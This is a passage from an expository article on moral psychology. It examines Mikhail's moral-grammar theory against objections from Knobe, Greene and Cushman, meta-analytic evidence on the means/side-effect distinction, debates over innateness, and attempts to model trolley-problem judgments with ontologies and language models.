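Answers to "in order to" questions might not show which tree people build either. Suppose someone says the man's death was only a side effect of the explosion, but also that the cavers killed him in order to get out. Both answers can't fit a strict act tree, because a side effect is on its own branch and nothing on that branch leads to the goal.

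She may have no single fixed tree, or she may be using words loosely. If she is using words loosely, she may use "killed" for the whole episode, including the dynamite, and separate the death from the explosion only when a question prompts her to. If people group the same events differently under different questions, we can infer the tree from an "in order to" sentence only when everyone takes its verbs to cover the same stretch of events.

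### Can a moral judgment change the tree?

The philosopher Joshua Knobe has raised a deeper objection about the order of Mikhail's steps. Many researchers had assumed that people first settle the facts, including what the agent did intentionally, and then judge the act. Knobe described this view to the magazine The Psychologist as "a one-way relationship between the two domains". His experiments suggest that people's moral judgments also affect what they think the agent did intentionally.

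In the best known of them, the chairman of a company approves a new programme to raise profits. He knows it will also harm the environment, and says he doesn't care. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme will help the environment instead, and he is just as indifferent, most people say he did not help it intentionally. Knobe also found that people are more willing to say that the chairman harmed the environment in order to raise profits than that he helped it in order to raise profits.

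On Mikhail's analysis, the two stories have the same action tree, with profit as the end and the environment on a side branch. In *Action Trees and Moral Judgment* (2010), Knobe argues that moral judgments can influence how people represent the tree. If so, the model is circular, because the deontic rules require a finished tree to produce a verdict, but that verdict would already have influenced the tree.

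Part of this objection fails because Mikhail's conversion rules are not morally neutral. They label effects as good or bad before they assign intentions, so the badness of pollution could affect the tree without any verdict on the chairman. But Mikhail's good intention prior should keep a bad effect off the main branch, whereas Knobe's participants seem to place it closer to that branch.

Levine and colleagues reply that the chairman says outright that he doesn't care about the environment, while Hank says nothing of the kind. People learn something about the chairman from his indifference to a harm that they wouldn't learn from indifference to a benefit. Levine and colleagues also point out that the effect is much weaker when researchers ask whether harming the environment was the chairman's intention, instead of whether he did it intentionally. People can call the harm intentional because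 he knowingly went ahead, even if they don't think he was aiming at it.

The second reply works for the word "intentionally", but Mikhail's own test for purpose uses "in order to", and Knobe's effect also appears with that phrase. Mikhail can still use the explanation that fits the cave case: "harmed the environment" may serve as a name for the whole policy, which the chairman adopted to make money, while "helped the environment" may be a less natural name for it. This would preserve the one-way order, since the moral difference would affect how people describe the act and not how they represent it. It would also make the tree harder to observe, because to learn which tree the deontic rules apply to, researchers would first have to find a question whose wording does not change the answer.

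## What produces the verdicts: rules, emotion or learning

Even if researchers could observe people's act trees directly, they would still have to find out how a tree leads to a verdict. Mikhail claims that his rules are enough to produce the verdicts people give, that people's minds apply those rules, and that the rules are innate. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the other two. Joshua Greene, Mikhail's best-known opponent, mainly disputes the second, because he thinks the usual verdict on Footbridge comes from an emotional reaction.

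### Twenty-five violent stories

In 2001 Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged moral dilemmas. They wanted to know why people treat Bystander and Footbridge differently, but brain scans are too noisy to compare just two stories. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, explains that they therefore needed a set of stories like each one and had to guess which features mattered. They called a story "personal" if the act would seriously injure a particular person or group and the injury did not come from deflecting an existing threat. Footbridge met this test, while Bystander went into the "impersonal" set with all the other stories that failed it.

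The 25 personal stories produced more activity in several brain regions associated with emotion, including the amygdala. Greene's conclusion, known as his dual-process theory, was that automatic emotional responses lead people to reject killing one person to save several, while slower, controlled reasoning about harms and benefits leads them to approve.

Mikhail went through the same stories as a lawyer would. He found that 22 of the 25 personal stories describe purposeful battery, intentional homicide or both. Two describe rape or sexual battery, and one describes a negligent failure to rescue. Only five of the 19 impersonal stories contain a battery, and only one of those is purposeful. The other 14 include fraud, tax evasion, insider trading, theft, and choices between risks in vaccination and environmental policy. Greene and colleagues had in effect compared reactions to violent crime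 with reactions to a mixture of mostly non-violent wrongs and policy problems. Mikhail thinks people unconsciously recognise an act as battery, rape or murder, and that the emotion follows from this recognition.

This is a serious criticism of the stimuli, since comparing responses to murder and tax evasion does little to explain why people distinguish one killing from another. But it doesn't establish Mikhail's order of events. Lawmakers presumably forbade violence partly because it horrifies people, so almost any set of horrifying stories would include many crimes, whether or not the hearer's mind contains a definition of battery. The legal label also doesn't determine the verdict. Greene notes that people reliably disagree about some of the personal stories, although nearly all of them describe batteries. Mikhail considers the available legal defences weak, which makes the disagreement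 harder for him to explain.

The mixture of stories also undermined some of Greene's other evidence. In 2001 he and his colleagues had reported that people took longer to approve of a personal harm than to condemn it, as if they first had to overcome a reaction against it. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the difference arose because people quickly condemned harms that had no compelling justification. The difference disappeared when the analysis included only stories with a real conflict. Greene accepts this correction but argues that his claim about emotion never depended on how he sorted the stories.

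His best evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion. In the difficult personal dilemmas, these patients approved of the harm about five times as often as the comparison group. Mikhail's criticism of the stimuli cannot explain this difference, because both groups judged the same stories. Perhaps the patients still recognise a battery but no longer care about it, in which case emotion helps to produce the normal verdict even if recognition comes first.

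Other evidence for emotion is weaker. Greene cites an experiment in which a distracting task slowed people's approving judgments but not their disapproving ones. If approval depends on controlled reasoning, distracting or hurrying people should also make them approve less often, but experiments of this kind, taken together, show little or no such shift. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* pooled 50 studies in which experimenters made people feel disgusted, for example with a bad smell, before or while they made moral judgments. The disgust made judgments harsher by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and this effect disappeared after a correction for publication bias. So a passing bad feeling probably has little effect on people's verdicts. This finding is compatible with Greene's theory, which concerns the emotion that the act itself arouses.

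### The push and the plan

In *Solving the Trolley Problem* (2016), Greene replaces the personal/impersonal distinction with a more precise one. He says that people object most strongly when an agent harms someone as a means and does so by personal force, meaning force from the agent's own muscles. He and his colleagues had tested four ways of getting a workman off the bridge. The agent could push him by hand, push him with a pole, or drop him through a trapdoor using a switch either beside him or far away. Participants condemned pushing with the pole about as strongly as pushing by hand, but were more lenient about the trapdoor.

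Ned and the agent in Footbridge both use a man as a means, but far fewer people approved of the act in Footbridge. Personal force could explain the difference, since the agent in Footbridge shoves the man while Ned only throws a switch.

But personal force seems to matter only when the harm is a means. Greene proposes that people have an automatic alarm that checks a plan for harm before they act. A plan contains a goal and the steps toward it. In Footbridge, those steps include pushing a man into a train, which sets off the alarm. In Bystander, the steps are throwing the switch and diverting the train away from the five. The death of the man on the side track is not one of these steps, so the alarm does not go off. The bystander still knows that he will die, but only the slower process takes his death into account, by weighing it against five deaths. If people judge other agents by imagining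 themselves performing the act, the same alarm would affect those judgments too.

This version of Greene's theory is much closer to Mikhail's than the 2001 version was. The alarm needs a representation of means and ends, which the main branch of an act tree provides. Greene and Mikhail still disagree about whether the mind adds legal categories to that representation and whether it applies a rule to it.

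Greene admits that his theory is incomplete. People object somewhat more to harm used as a means even when nobody uses personal force. They also judge some non-violent harms, including damage to property and an unfair rise in the price of a cancer drug, less severely when those harms are indirect side effects. People also dislike firing a fake gun at someone. Greene's distinction based on personal force doesn't explain this reaction, because pulling a trigger involves no personal force against the victim. A prohibition of harmful battery doesn't explain it either, because a fake gun causes no harmful contact.

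### A by-product of learning

Greene thinks the most promising way to deal with these cases is a theory of learning by the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett. It distinguishes two ways of choosing an action. In model-based learning, an agent works out what the action will cause. In model-free learning, the agent attaches a value to the action itself, based on how similar actions have turned out before. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing when it is full, and leave the food on the floor. Similarly, someone who has learned that shooting at people is terrible may recoil from doing it even with a fake gun.

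Cushman uses this mechanism to explain the difference between means and side effects. To make a sandwich, a person needs bread, so getting bread becomes a sub-goal. She doesn't consider every possible sub-goal, because she has learned from experience which ones tend to work. She has also learned that hurting someone is usually a bad sub-goal, so she is reluctant to adopt it even when it would save lives. A foreseen side effect is not a sub-goal, so this mechanism attaches no value to it, and only model-based reasoning can count it against the action.

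If Cushman is right, the distinction should also appear where morality is not at stake. He has preliminary, unpublished evidence that it affects purely self-interested choices, such as whether to smear oneself with animal faeces to keep a wolf away. He and Liane Young also ran an experiment about a boat pilot who speeds off to photograph seals, causing some seaweed to fall from the back. Participants were more likely to say the pilot intended the seaweed to fall if losing it was a means of reaching the seals.

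Mikhail can accept the seaweed result, since he builds his trees from a general theory of action and applies deontic rules only afterwards. The faeces example would be harder for him to explain if it holds up, because the prohibition of battery does not cover what people do to themselves. Cushman also asks why evolution would have produced a special moral rule of this kind when the victim dies either way. This is a reason to doubt that the rule is an adaptation, but people could still learn and apply it.

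His more direct objection is that the effect is small. On a scale from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely wrong), people rate Bystander near 4 and Footbridge near 5. When experimenters remove the other differences between such cases, the distinction between means and side effects changes the average rating by only about 0.3 points. Mikhail's model permits one act and forbids the other, but the distinction seems to shift people's judgments only slightly.

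### How large is the effect?

Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, combined 101 published and unpublished studies, which had 24,058 participants in total. They measured the effect in standard deviations to make results from different scales comparable, and separated studies in which the agent touched or pushed the victim only in the means story from studies without this confound.

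| Design of the study | Personal contact in the means story | No such contact |
|---|---|---|
| Different people judged each story | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| The same people judged both stories | 0.71 | 0.24 |

To interpret the top row, suppose we pick one reader of the side-effect story and one reader of the means story at random. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.99 means that the side-effect reader will be more lenient about 76 per cent of the time. With an effect of 0.41, this falls to about 61 per cent, and 50 per cent would mean no difference. The estimate of 0.41 is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.80.

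The looping-track stories show the same uncertainty. In Mikhail's early work, 62 per cent of people allowed Oscar's act and 48 per cent allowed Ned's, close to the gap Hauser and colleagues later found. But Feltz and May list two studies with no gap. Each act was allowed by 89 per cent of people in one study and 77 per cent in the other. They think studies that did not detect the effect probably had too few participants.

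They consider several explanations for why contact matters so much. Perhaps people care only about the combination of contact and harm as a means, as Greene's theory suggests. Or contact may help people notice that the agent is using someone, just as opening your eyes helps you see that an apple is red without being part of what makes it red. The second explanation fits Mikhail's theory better, and researchers could test it with the "in order to" questions from the act-tree experiments. If contact only helps people notice that someone is being used, then people who agree that Ned makes the train hit the man in order to save the five should condemn him about as often as they condemn the agent in Footbridge.

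The average effect alone cannot show whether people are applying a strict rule or being nudged toward a verdict. If a minority of people apply a strict prohibition and the rest do not notice the loop, the average will move only a little. Individual ratings would be more informative, because a strict rule should push some people's ratings to the end of the scale, while a nudge should shift most people's ratings slightly.

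### Are the rules innate?

Mikhail's case for innateness rests on what he calls the poverty of the moral stimulus. Children acquire a moral sense quickly and easily, he argues, and the best explanation is an innate programme for acquiring it. Martin points out that this argument depends on first showing that people have a moral grammar. Mikhail also appeals to prohibitions of murder and rape, which appear to be universal or nearly so, and to the widespread use of intention and causation in law.

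The evidence from trolley problems is mixed. May (2014), in *Moral Judgment and Deontology*, reports that the contrast between Bystander and Footbridge appears in several cultures and in children as young as three. He also notes some evidence that East Asian participants are slightly less willing than Western ones to sacrifice one person for several. He points out that such differences would count against universal rules, but not against the idea that people follow rules.

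Agreement across cultures is weak evidence of innateness. People everywhere can be hurt, and children everywhere presumably get into trouble for hurting others, so similar experience could teach similar rules. Opponents of innateness add that children could learn these rules with mental abilities that evolved for other purposes. Cushman proposes that the principle of double effect emerges from the way a child learns to plan, in which case nobody would have to teach it to her. Martin also argues that Mikhail's model cannot explain differences between men's and women's judgments, or people's partiality towards relatives, the young and members of their own group, and adds that morality could be innate without resembling a grammar.

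*Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews when people's moral judgments take account of intentions. Participants in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave more weight to mental states than participants in eight small-scale societies did. Adults who are busy with another task condemn accidental harm more harshly, even though they still recognise it as accidental. Kupfer and colleagues think people share a flexible system that considers intentions when doing so is worth the effort.

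Most of this research compares intended harm with accidents, so it doesn't directly test whether people distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect. But according to Kupfer and colleagues, children of about three often blame accidental and intentional harm equally. This suggests another explanation for the results from young children. If children that age still distinguish Bystander from Footbridge, they may be reacting to the shove rather than the agent's plan.

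### Could a computer do it?

A computer program could by itself establish only one of the three claims, that the rules are enough to produce the verdicts. Given the finished act trees for Bystander and Footbridge, a short program would forbid the act if it found a harmful battery on the main branch, and otherwise compare the good and bad effects. Swartz's *Silicon at the Switch* proposed a computational moral grammar for solving trolley problems, and Mikhail wrote his definition of battery as a formula partly with machine ethics in mind.

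*A Universal Moral Grammar (UMG) Ontology* (DeBellis, 2018) shows how much a programmer may have to supply. In computing, an ontology is a formal description of concepts and their relations, from which software can draw inferences. DeBellis used one to represent more than 40 moral choices. He entered the alternatives, their results and the well-being of the people affected, and wrote the rules for choosing between the alternatives. One rule picks the alternative with the higher average well-being, and another picks the one with the smaller spread in well-being, which he treats as fairer.

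To apply these two rules to the trolley cases, we can give each survivor a well-being of 1 and each dead person 0. Acting leaves five of the six people alive, for an average of 5/6, while refraining leaves one alive, for an average of 1/6. Under the well-being rule, the agent should therefore act in both Bystander and Footbridge. The fairness rule ranks acting and refraining equally in both cases, because five ones and a zero have the same spread as five zeros and a one. Neither rule reproduces the pattern of human judgments, since the numbers leave out how the man dies. DeBellis's other rules cover ideas such as the golden rule and favouring relatives, but he lists no rule for battery or double effect. His ontology shows that software can represent moral theories, but it does not test Mikhail's.

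Language models can read a story directly, and their developers don't have to write the moral rules by hand. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 400 short test items from diagrams of causes and effects. They gave items from ten scenarios to 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Both the people and the models rated harm as less permissible, and more intended, when it was a means. Whether the harm would have happened anyway affected the people's permissibility ratings more than twice as much as whether it was a means.

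This early result comes from models that newer ones have long since overtaken, and the harms were all mild. The items' wording is a more lasting problem. In one item, an architect called Noor renovates a park, which deprives residents of a place they love. The item explicitly presents this "as a means" to improving the facilities. But the renovation would work just as well if nobody missed the old place, so by the test that separates Ned from Oscar, the residents' disappointment is a side effect. GPT-4 could not reliably tell means from side effects when writing the items, so Fränken and colleagues had to supervise that step.

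A language model that responds to the words "as a means" has skipped the part of the task that Mikhail thinks people perform unconsciously. If a model distinguished between means and side effects without such a label, that would be some evidence that the distinction can be learned. However, the model would have learned from far more text than any child encounters, much of it written by people who already make the distinction. Researchers could test this by giving a current model new versions of Ned's and Oscar's stories that never mention means or intentions, and asking the "in order to" questions as well as the moral one.
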